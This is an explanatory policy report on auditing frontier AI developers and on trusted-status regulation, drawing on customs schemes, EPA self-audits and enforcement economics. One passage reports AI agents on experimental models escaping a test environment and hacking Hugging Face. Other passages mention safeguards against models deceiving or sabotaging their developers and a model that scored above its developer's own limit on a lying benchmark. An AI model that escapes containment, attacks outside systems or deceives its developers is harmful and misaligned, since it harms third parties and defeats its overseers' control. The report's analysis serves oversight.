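# Audit regimes for frontier AI developers and self-assessment by trusted developers

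## Audits, self-assessment and trusted status

An audit regime for frontier AI developers is a set of rules and institutions through which outsiders check how the companies that train the most capable AI models handle the dangers those models pose. Lawmakers worry chiefly about severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The leading companies each publish a safety framework, a document setting out how the company will test for such risks and what it will do when it finds them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in May 2025, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have similar laws, according to *Toward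 a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Few outsiders check whether the companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large international group of experts, calls outside assessments limited so far, partly because no standardised external audits exist. Regulators in other industries also have too few inspectors for the firms they oversee, and some have responded by granting trusted status, a formal standing that a firm earns through its record and internal controls. Firms with this status get lighter or faster treatment, and the regulator can withdraw the status. Customs authorities run such schemes for traders, and food regulators run them for farms.

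### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "audit" loosely for almost any check on an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model or of the organisation behind it, such as how often a model gives working instructions for a dangerous procedure. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computation it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure other people that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit usually includes evaluations and verifications, but test scores alone are not an audit, even if an outsider ran the tests. The confidence an audit deserves depends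 on the auditor's access, time and methods, which the paper grades in four assurance levels.

An auditor also needs to know which question to answer. A compliance audit asks whether the company followed its own framework or some other stated rule. An adequacy assessment asks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk. (Homewood and colleagues speak of compliance and adequacy "reviews", and keep "audit" for more formal checks, often against legal duties.)

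Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and requires a senior executive to sign a memo on the results. The developer asks its new model twenty questions, and the model answers nearly all of them as well as an expert would. The executive signs the memo and the model goes on sale. A compliance auditor would pass the developer because it ran the test and got the signature, but an adequacy assessor would fail it because twenty questions are too few and the framework doesn't specify any result that would stop a release.

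Anthropic may already be able to pass an audit by promising little. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes how Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. On her account, the document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed policy stays voluntary. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably pass it, and the public would learn little. This is a critic's reading of the document, but her argument applies to any company that can choose how much to promise.

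The main reason to settle for a compliance audit is that judging adequacy requires a standard, and nobody has agreed on one yet. Gallagher reports policy analyst Dean Ball's view that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards now. In the meantime, compliance audits can catch a company that breaks its promises, and they give outsiders a reason to read those promises closely.

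### From self-assessment to government inspection

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, compared several ways of checking firms in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). These methods, together with delegation, can be put in a rough order.

| Arrangement | Who judges the firm | What the regulator does | Familiar example |
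|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The firm | Receives the firm's statement, at most | A developer's report on its own safety framework |
| Self-assessment with inspection | The firm, and inspectors for a sample of firms | Chooses whom to inspect and punishes false statements | Income tax returns |
| Delegation | Staff of the firm who exercise the regulator's powers | Appoints and supervises those staff | Aircraft certification in the United States |
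| Paid outside auditor | A private body that the firm hires | Accredits and oversees the auditors | Safety testing of children's products |
| Government inspection | Public officials | Does the checking | On-site bank examinations |

Delegation and outside auditing both put private people to work on a public task, but they differ considerably in law. ACUS notes that under most outside-auditor programmes, agencies keep their regulatory authority and rely on the auditor only for technical findings. Under delegation, an employee of the manufacturer can grant an approval that would otherwise need a public official. Brundage and colleagues conclude that self-certification and delegation create dangerous conflicts of interest, based on the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, where they believe commercial pressure overrode safety. Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the firm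 they audit usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients.

Auditors on a higher rung are more independent, but not always more competent. Government inspectors have no obligations to the firm, but most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour private auditors under public oversight.

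In practice, arrangements often combine several rungs. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers in the accord that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the reports. These layers span several rungs on paper, but every layer ultimately answers to the company because the accord is voluntary, sets no technical standard for the auditor to apply, carries no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising it. SB 53 sits somewhat higher because it has legal force. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as trusting companies to shape their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. Gallagher objects that the law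 contains no mechanism for independent verification. CSIS's account of the text partly supports her, since using an outside auditor is optional and developers need only disclose whether they used one. Illinois, by contrast, requires outside assessment.

### What a regulator gains and risks by trusting firms

The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* takes it as given that no inspectorate can visit everyone. It argues that the choice is between arbitrary selection, when inspectors run out of time, and deliberate selection by risk. One way to select is to trust some firms. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Earned Recognition* scheme means fewer inspections for compliant farms, dairies and feed businesses that belong to approved assurance schemes, so officials can concentrate on less compliant ones. ACUS adds that private checkers can bring expertise an agency lacks, visit more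 often, and work in countries where the agency has no staff.

The risk is that a firm keeps its trusted status after the behaviour that earned it has lapsed. A firm that expects no inspections has less reason to maintain its controls, and the regulator loses the evidence that would reveal the decline. British enforcement authorities therefore still check a percentage of scheme members and can remove their status, and the OECD accepts a minimum frequency of inspection to keep supervision credible.

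Selection by risk also depends on how risk is defined. The OECD defines it as the likelihood of an adverse event combined with its severity, and warns that a high risk is very different from a high likelihood of violation. For example, a hypothetical firm with a 10 percent chance each year of a violation that would cost the public $1 million has an expected annual loss of $100,000. A second firm with a 0.1 percent chance each year of a violation that would cost $10 billion has an expected annual loss of $10 million, so it carries a hundred times the risk despite being far less likely to commit a violation.

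That arithmetic explains why tiering by size or hazard can conflict with tiering by record, though people often confuse the two. The first gives more scrutiny to firms that could do more damage, while the second gives less scrutiny to firms that have behaved well. Good behaviour is evidence of how likely a firm is to cause harm, but not of how severe that harm would be.

American bank regulators consider both a bank's size and its record when deciding how often to examine it. Banks below a size limit can qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12, and in 2026 the federal bank regulatory agencies raised that limit from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion. To qualify, a bank must also be well managed and well capitalised. Under the earlier limit, the OCC, one of those agencies, also excluded banks that were under a formal enforcement order or had changed hands in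 the past year, and it could return a bank to the 12-month cycle.

Frontier AI laws mostly sort developers into tiers by size and hazard. The American bills that CSIS compares often select developers by training computation, together with computing cost or revenue. Any company that might seek trusted status as a frontier developer is by definition in the top tier, where the bank rule would give no relief. ACUS would also be wary, since it recommends high degrees of rigour and independence wherever a violation could do serious harm. A trusted-developer scheme would need evidence either that a good record is a strong indicator of the chance of disaster, or that the company can have faster treatment without less scrutiny. The first is hard to show for rare events, because a company with a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would still get through ten years without one about 82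 percent of the time.

### Four roles of a frontier developer

A frontier developer can build a system, write the standard it must meet, design the tests and keep the evidence. In dairy farming, these roles are divided. The farmer produces the milk, but other people write the hygiene rules and choose the laboratory tests, and an inspector can take a sample from a shop. The more of these roles a scheme leaves with the developer, the more trust it generally requires.

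The main argument for trusting developers is that they know their systems from building them. But they also have a stake in the results of any assessment. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that judge whether their own systems are too risky to release while competing on capability and speed, and safety teams that come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early.

A dispute over OpenAI shows why it matters who writes the standard. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that this level required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" but rejected that reading, pointing to a narrower one in the safety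 report it had released with the model. Gallagher notes that two outside commentators found the wording clear, and that no independent body could settle the question before release. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented such safeguards, this time for models used inside the company.

The same dispute involved the tests. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards applied only to a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. According to Gallagher, the company said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so it had no reliable test for when the safeguards applied. OpenAI also judges the safeguards itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage of its framework that gives this task to an internal group. Using someone else's test does not fully solve the problem, because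 the developer may still decide when it applies. Gallagher's example is xAI, which set a limit of 50 percent on a benchmark for lying, then a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

Control of the evidence may be the hardest role to take away from a developer. A regulator can buy a toy and test it, but it cannot buy an unreleased model or the logs of an internal experiment. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Before suing, the state had subpoenaed records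 and received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to a passage of the complaint in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI answers that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and has engaged constructively with the state. No court has tested the allegations. But the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state, despite its legal powers to compel disclosure, says it cannot tell how far the violations went.

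Other institutions can take over some of these roles. American companies keep their own books, but an independent board writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees that board, and outside auditors examine the accounts. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it agreed to give four outside organisations access to models, source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These organisations can design their own tests and see evidence that outsiders normally cannot, but their access depends on agreements with OpenAI rather than a legal right.

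### Rules for companies and rules for models

Trusted status belongs to a company, while many early proposals for AI law attached duties to particular models, usually those trained with more than a set amount of computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules that apply to the company, because some serious risks do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, fail to screen employees who then sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Two models might also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone, for example a capable autonomous agent and a weaker model that contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen.

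They compare AI developers with banks and drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so supervisors watch the bank itself. A frontier developer keeps changing its systems and uses them internally before release, or without ever releasing them. The models in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were experimental, so a rule that applied only on release would have come too late.

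Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a perverse incentive in any rule that takes effect once a model shows dangerous properties, since a developer could avoid the rule by not looking for them. As an illustration, they propose covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This spending threshold is easier to administer and exempts small firms, but it would miss one that builds something dangerous cheaply. Tests of individual models are still needed, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some requirements on models within a regime that covers the developer's activities as a whole.

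## When inspecting trusted firms less often can work

Economic models of enforcement usually start with a firm that cares only about money. In each period, the firm can comply with a rule at a cost c, or violate it and pay a fine F if an inspector comes. If inspectors come with probability p, a violation costs the firm pF on average, so the firm complies when pF is at least c. If compliance costs 10 and the fine is 20, the regulator has to inspect at least half the time.

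Under this one-period rule, a regulator that inspects trusted firms less often gives them a reason to cheat unless it also raises the fine. Real firms often comply more than the rule predicts. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a paper on American environmental enforcement, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violators it finds, and the penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance. Firms still comply a significant part of the time. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers the explanation that what a firm does now affects how closely the regulator watches it later.

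### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a lightly inspected group with small fines and a strict group with frequent inspections and larger fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the strict group. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back. Being in the light group is a simple form of trusted status.

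Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the light group, inspectors come 20 percent of the time and the fine is 50, so the expected fine for a violator is 10. In the strict group, they come 50 percent of the time and the fine is 300, so the expected fine is 150. Compliance costs 200, more than either expected fine, so the one-period rule predicts that no firm will ever comply.

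But a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90 percent chance of returning to the light group, where violating costs little. Suppose the firm starts in the strict group and counts each period's costs at 90 percent of the previous period's. Complying forever costs it 2,000 in total, and violating forever costs 1,500. If it complies until it returns to the light group and then violates, it expects to pay about 877. The chance of returning makes firms in the strict group comply even when compliance costs up to about 350 per period, more than twice the expected fine. Economists call this extra deterrence "leverage."

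The drawback is that firms violate the rules while they are in the trusted group and comply only in the strict group. In this example, the firm has a 20 percent chance each period of moving to the strict group and a 45 percent chance of leaving it, so it is in the strict group, and complies, only about 31 percent of the time. If the chance of returning to the trusted group after a passed inspection drops from 90 percent to 10 percent, the prospect of returning is no longer enough to make the firm comply, and it violates the rules in both groups.

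Cason and Gangadharan had 114 Purdue University students make these choices for real money. With the numbers above, the students complied 11 percent of the time in the light group and 63 percent in the strict group, where the theory predicts zero and 100. They violated more when compliance cost more or when it was harder to return to the light group, though these effects were smaller than the model predicts. Undergraduates playing for about $13 are weak evidence of how a company with a legal department would behave, but they did mostly cheat while trusted, as the theory predicts.

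For severe risks, the most important limit is that sorting firms into two groups saves nothing if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, as Friesen (2001) shows in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. A firm that always complies never pays a fine in either group, so the prospect of moving to the strict group doesn't deter it from violating. The expected fine in the light group must therefore cover the whole cost of compliance, just as in the one-period rule. In Friesen's cheapest scheme for partial compliance, the regulator never inspects the light group, moves firms into the strict group at random, and accepts that firms violate while they are in the light group. That may be tolerable for a pollutant that does damage in proportion to its quantity, but it would be a bad choice where a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

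### What trusted status has to be worth

The light group in Harrington's model attracts firms only because they can cheat there at low cost. Trusted status can deter more if it brings a benefit that honest firms also want, as faster clearance at the border does for trusted traders in customs. Call the value of that benefit B, measured as what a firm loses when the regulator withdraws its status. Two more quantities matter: d, the chance that an inspection detects a violation, and r, the chance that the regulator really withdraws the status after detecting one. As a simplification, which goes beyond Harrington's own model, the firm complies when

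c ≤ p·d·(F + r·B)

The right-hand side is what the firm expects to lose by violating. The firm pays the fine, and may also lose its status, only if an inspector comes and finds the violation.

In the earlier example, c is 10 and F is 20. If trusted status is worth 8 a year and a firm caught cheating loses it for five years, B is 40, ignoring any discount for later years.

| Situation | d | r | Inspection rate needed |
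|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only, no trusted status | 1 | – | 50% |
| Trusted status, perfect detection, certain withdrawal | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| Inspections catch 30% of violations | 0.3 | 1 | 56% |
| Regulator withdraws status one time in four | 1 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Both weaknesses together | 0.3 | 0.25 | No rate is enough |

The threat of losing trusted status triples the penalty, from 20 to 60, which lets the regulator cut inspections by two thirds. This is the case for trusted status, but it depends on good detection. If inspectors catch only 30 percent of violations, they have to inspect more than half the time to deter them. The status still helps, because with the fine alone, no inspection rate would be enough at that level of detection. If the detection probability d falls below about 0.17 (10 divided by 60), the firm gains by violating even if inspectors come every time and the regulator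 always withdraws the status when they catch a violation.

A regulator considering fewer visits needs evidence of how often its visits detect violations. Doubling the chance that a visit detects a violation (d) deters as much as doubling the chance of a visit (p), and it may be cheaper. Reducing p may also reduce d, because inspectors who rarely visit a firm can lose the familiarity that helps them notice problems. For frontier AI, d is probably the weakest part of deterrence, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

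Raising B can also lower r, which offsets some of the added deterrence. The more a status is worth, the harder a company will fight to keep it, and the more a regulator may hesitate to take it away.

### Where the simple condition fails

The condition assumes that a later penalty can offset a violation. But fines and lost privileges come after the harm, and neither can exceed what the company has to lose, while a disaster could do the public far more damage. The gain from violating could also be very large. If skipping a safety test let a developer release a model before its rivals, the gain would include the value of that lead. In the example, a firm that saves 70 by violating will do so even under perfect inspection, because it can lose at most 60. A regulator that cannot tolerate the harm has to check before the dangerous step, and trusted status is a poor reason to skip that check.

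Some violations are accidents, and the threat of punishment can't deter a company that doesn't know it is breaking a rule. Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 30 percent of real violations but also wrongly report a violation at 10 percent of the compliant firms they visit. Complying then lowers a firm's chance of being reported at an inspection by only 20 percentage points, so the inspection rate needed to deter violations rises from 56 percent to 83 percent. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) adds such errors to the two-group model, where they affect both the fines and the moves between groups. Errors are especially harmful when exclusion is permanent. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a model by the economist Joseph Greenberg that adds a group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Adding this group can cut violations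 dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in it and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period.

Firms also differ, and regulators don't know their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that firms are identical and the regulator knows these costs. In the example with perfect detection and certain withdrawal, a firm with a compliance cost of 5 needs an inspection rate of about 8 percent, while one with a cost of 15 needs 25 percent. A uniform rate of 17 percent wastes effort on the low-cost firm and fails to deter the high-cost one. A good record doesn't fully distinguish the two, because a firm may have complied only while compliance was cheap.

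Finally, an agency that relies on a company's staff, products or goodwill will find it hard to punish that company. American aviation regulators' reliance on Boeing's employees shows how r can become low. Leniency can also be deliberate. *Regulatory dealing* proposes, as an alternative to Harrington's explanation, that an agency tolerates violations in some areas to win more compliance in others. This may be sensible for an agency with weak powers, but a company that knows about the bargain has little to fear in the areas where it is treated leniently.

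### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A regulator can also save inspections by getting violators to come forward. In Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), a violator who reports pays a reduced penalty for sure, equal to the full penalty multiplied by the chance of inspection. If the fine is 20 and the inspection rate is 50 percent, a firm that reports pays 10. A violation costs the firm the same on average whether it reports or stays silent, so the offer doesn't make violations more attractive. In the model, firms that are indifferent report, and a slightly lower penalty would give them a reason to.

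Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections because the regulator doesn't have to investigate firms that confess. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms violate a rule and the regulator inspects half of all firms, which takes 500 inspections. If the 300 violators report themselves, the regulator can inspect half of the other 700 and achieve the same deterrence with 350 inspections.

Kaplow and Shavell also show that the best inspection rate is always above zero. If violators who stay silent are never inspected, they have no reason to report and pay even a small penalty. Cutting the inspection rate from 50 percent to 10 percent also weakens deterrence, because the penalty for those who report must then fall from 10 to 2, and the expected cost of violating falls with it. Self-reporting lowers the cost of a given level of inspection, but it can't make up for the deterrence lost when the regulator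 inspects less.

The argument assumes that violators know what they did. A company can avoid knowing by not checking, and it has a reason not to check if regulators can use its internal audits against it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how American firms raised this worry about environmental audits. Several states responded by keeping audit documents out of court. The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy is narrower. It reduces or waives penalties for a firm that finds a violation itself, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify.

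Concessions to firms that audit themselves can backfire if they are too large. Guerrero and Innes compared state laws using industry data from 1989 to 2003. They found that legal privilege for audits and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, whereas sweeping immunity increased it by weakening firms' incentive to prevent it. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which firms that report their own violations must face a lower penalty, but one still large enough to deter violations.

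### Do firms that police themselves comply better?

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms which disclosed violations under the EPA's policy and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these firms, and Toffel and Short judge that this was warranted.

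In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not, and followed them for up to five years. Each match was in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two years before the disclosure. The disclosing facilities had 20 percent fewer one-time toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, than their matches. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, against an earlier average of 1.7. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17 percent.

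Most of the improvement came from facilities that already had clean records. Their releases fell by 23 percent, and so did their inspections. Among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily be chance, and regulators inspected them no less than before. Regulators could tell the two groups apart because they had been inspecting both for years, and no frontier developer has a comparable record yet.

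Facilities report their own toxic releases, so the study's main outcome depends partly on their honesty. They also chose whether to disclose, and matching on past records can't rule out that something else, such as a new manager, led a facility both to disclose and to operate better. Evidence from other settings is less encouraging. Among hazardous-waste generators in Michigan, auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

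The kinds of violations firms disclose also give reason for caution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that over 90 percent of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. It suggests that some firms may report minor violations to discourage inspections or distract regulators from larger problems. An AI developer could similarly report a late document and say nothing about a failed safeguard, so the number of self-reports would be a poor measure of candour.

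Firms may not disclose violations out of good character alone. The draft of the 2011 study cites earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently scrutinized them more closely. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with poor records are significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence. Inspections also have a direct effect. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection. A regulator risks losing that benefit each time it skips one.

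## Trusted traders in customs

Customs authorities run some of the oldest and largest trusted-status schemes. The United States launched the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. In 2005 the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body of customs administrations, adopted the SAFE Framework, a set of standards for securing international trade. Under the framework, national customs authorities can approve companies that meet the standards as authorised economic operators (AEOs). The EU has granted AEO status since 2008.

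AEOs manage more than 80 percent of the EU's exports and about three quarters of its imports, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023). Because AEOs handle so much trade, a small cut in their inspection rate frees many inspectors to check other traders. Suppose AEOs bring in 75 percent of import shipments, and customs can inspect 3 percent of all import shipments. If customs inspects only 1 percent of the AEOs' shipments, it can inspect 9 percent of the rest.

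### One importer, from application to violation

The EU grants two types of authorised economic operator (AEO) status, one for simpler customs procedures and one for security. The European Commission's criteria for both include a clean record on customs and tax rules, no criminal offences related to the business, good record-keeping and financial solvency. The customs type also requires professional competence, and the security type requires measures such as controlled access to warehouses.

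Suppose a Dutch company that imports bicycles applies for trusted trader status in 2028 under the EU's new customs code (Council of the EU, *Position of the Council at first reading*, 2026). The company fills in a self-assessment questionnaire about its organisation, compliance record, accounting and logistics, finances, staff skills and security. Customs officials then visit and compare the answers with what the company does, for example by tracing past shipments from order to payment. They find that a buyer can change a bicycle's country of origin in the company's database without anyone checking. Customs normally has 120 days to decide after accepting an application, but it can give the company extra time to fix the problem. The company adds a second approval for such changes and gets the status.

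From then on, customs checks the company's goods and documents less often. Customs can still inspect a shipment because of a specific threat, as Agencia Tributaria's *Fewer physical and documentary controls* explains. The company must monitor its own compliance continuously, keep internal controls that catch irregular transactions, and tell customs without delay about anything that could affect its status. At least every three years, officials must examine the company's activities and records in depth, including on site. EU lawmakers added this minimum because national practices diverged and authorities had trouble monitoring AEOs.

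In 2030 a new supplier sends the company 20 shipments of Chinese bicycles labelled as Vietnamese, worth €600,000 in total. If the EU charges an extra duty of 40 percent on Chinese bicycles, the company has underpaid by €240,000. The company finds the error through its own controls and reports it to customs.

Customs collects the missing duty, but the company's status depends on whether it has committed a "serious infringement or repeated infringements". Twenty false declarations could count as one mistake or twenty. Customs can suspend the status while the company improves its controls, or revoke it if the company no longer meets the conditions. Officials must annul the status, normally from the day it began, if they discover that the company knowingly gave false answers in its application and that true answers would have changed the decision.

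The outcome for the company could also depend on where it is based. The European Court of Auditors (2023) examined how five member states ran the scheme. The Irish Times reports that each state the auditors visited interpreted "serious" and "repeated" differently, and that Ireland had no clear definition and decided case by case. Ireland also didn't automatically recognise AEOs approved by other member states, although EU law requires it. The Commission agreed to issue more precise guidance.

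The auditors considered the programme solid overall but uneven. In their survey, 60 percent of AEOs had noticed fewer controls, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*. The others may have had fewer controls without noticing, but a benefit they don't notice gives them little reason to protect their status.

### CTPAT and importers that test themselves

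CTPAT is voluntary and covers security. A company submits documents to show that it meets minimum criteria, which range from screening employees to controlling the seals on containers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the programme, then places it in one of three tiers, described in GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency:

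- **Tier 1:** CBP has accepted the company's application and documents. Benefits are conditional.
- **Tier 2:** CBP specialists have validated the company's practices and found that they meet the criteria.
- **Tier 3:** CBP has found that the practices exceed the criteria.

CBP's targeting software gives every arriving shipment a risk score, which a higher membership tier can lower. Members' cargo therefore tends to face fewer examinations. Members can also use faster lanes at land borders and some seaports.

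In 2002 the US customs service created the Importer Self-Assessment programme to deal with the accuracy of customs declarations, which can be false even when the container is secure. Importers had to belong to CTPAT, keep written internal controls, test a sample of their own transactions every year, and disclose and correct the errors they found. In return, CBP removed them from the pool from which it selected companies for comprehensive audits. CBP later moved this work into CTPAT's Trade Compliance programme.

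US law gives importers a strong reason to disclose errors they find. The penalty for a negligent false declaration can reach twice the unpaid duty. An importer that reports the error before it learns of a formal investigation usually owes only the duty and interest. On an underpayment of $100,000, reporting can save the importer up to $200,000 in penalties. This rule is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's formula, under which the importer would still pay a reduced penalty.

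An importer could still draw a convenient sample or overlook its own errors. CBP can guard against this because each transaction has invoices, payment records and shipping documents, so an official can draw a new sample and repeat the test.

### Two decades of audits of CTPAT

GAO has criticised CBP's checks on CTPAT members since the programme's early years. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that validation was "not rigorous enough" to show that members' security measures were reliable, accurate and effective, and that CBP had no written guidelines on how much checking was adequate. By 2008 CBP had set minimum criteria and tied benefits to tiers, but GAO found that it still struggled to make consistent decisions and to measure whether the programme improved security. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) reported that a new data system had wrongly changed members' certification dates. CBP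 has since fixed the problems identified in that review.

The 2026 review looked at what happened when members were involved in security incidents, such as drug smuggling. CTPAT had almost 11,000 members, 157 staff and a budget of $40.5 million a year. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 480 members were involved in about 2,200 incidents, roughly 1 percent of the 215,000 that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain. Members accounted for over half of US cargo imports by value in 2023, so the programme seems to do well on these figures.

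But they are weak evidence that members are safer. Express carriers, which deliver huge numbers of parcels, were involved in 81 percent of all recorded incidents, so members' share of import value is a poor benchmark. CBP also finds fewer violations where it inspects less: if it opened members' containers a fifth as often as other companies', the same rate of smuggling would produce a fifth as many seizures. The count also leaves out incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices identified. Recorded incidents involving members rose fourfold between 2023 and 2024, which CBP attributes to recording more kinds of incident.

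CBP's guidance called for an investigation, known as a post-incident analysis, of every incident involving a member. GAO found that staff had carried out 35 in five years, covering less than 2 percent of incidents. CBP's records contain 166 suspensions and removals, or about one for every 13 incidents. GAO considers these records unreliable because some are missing and about 30 look like duplicates. A member may also be innocent, since smugglers can hide drugs in an honest carrier's truck. But even with generous allowances for these problems, companies usually kept their status after a recorded incident.

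CBP's handling of one air carrier shows how weak enforcement can be. In September 2021, CBP seized prescription medication in an incident involving the carrier and decided not to investigate, without recording a reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another incident the same day. By the end of September, it had been involved in 76 incidents since reinstatement, and GAO found no sign of further action against it.

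CBP also had no plan for the staff time such cases would require. Officials told GAO that this was partly because they didn't expect members to be involved in security incidents. This is a serious mistake, because a trusted-status scheme depends on a strong response to the few violations inspectors find.

### Trust and Check traders

The EU's customs reform gives companies more freedom if they are more transparent with customs. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 September 2026 (Eunews, 2026), and the law entered into force later that month. It keeps AEO status, partly so that smaller companies can still qualify, and adds a more demanding status called Trust and Check.

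To apply, a company needs at least two years of regular customs operations. Customs examines its data for the past three years before granting the status. The company must then send data on its goods and their compliance to customs as close to real time as technically possible. It also gives customs access to its accounting system, commercial and transport records, and tracking systems.

In return, customs can authorise the company to carry out some checks itself and release its own goods on the authorities' behalf. The company can also pay its duties later. Customs can still demand to see the goods, and if the company suspects that they break safety or other rules, it must notify customs immediately and let officials decide.

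| | AEO under the new EU code | CTPAT | Trust and Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before admission | Questionnaire, records and a site audit | Security documents, then validation for higher tiers | Criteria like those for AEOs, plus three years of data |
| Later checks | On-site at least every three years | Periodic revalidation | On-site at least every two years, plus continuous data |
| Main benefits | Fewer checks and simpler procedures | Lower risk scores and faster lanes | Releasing its own goods and paying duty later |
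| Response to violations | Suspension or revocation, with varying national interpretations | Suspension or removal at CBP's discretion | Mandatory suspension for fraud and for breaches of certain other rules |

The law requires the closest supervision for the companies with the most freedom. It also reduces the risk that a national authority will protect a local company. If there are signs of a violation, a new EU Customs Authority can check the trader and recommend suspending its trusted status. If the national authority doesn't act adequately, the Commission can require the member state to suspend or revoke that status.

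Trust and Check has no track record yet. Most of the code applies from September 2027, and companies can't release their own goods until July 2028. The EU Customs Data Hub, the shared system that will carry the data, opens to ordinary importers in March 2031 and becomes mandatory for them in March 2034. By the end of 2031, the Commission must report on how well national authorities supervise Trust and Check traders.

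### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

Customs authorities oversee thousands of companies, so they have to choose which ones to examine closely. They can also compare a company's record with those of many similar ones, and can usually suspend a company without disrupting trade. There are far fewer frontier developers. CTPAT's budget works out at about $3,700 per member. Split among the twelve AI companies that had safety frameworks in May 2025, it would come to about $3.4 million each. The number of developers therefore wouldn't force a regulator to choose among them, but a shortage of inspectors with the right skills still could. Suspending one developer could also disrupt many customers, perhaps including the government itself, which would make a threat of suspension less credible.

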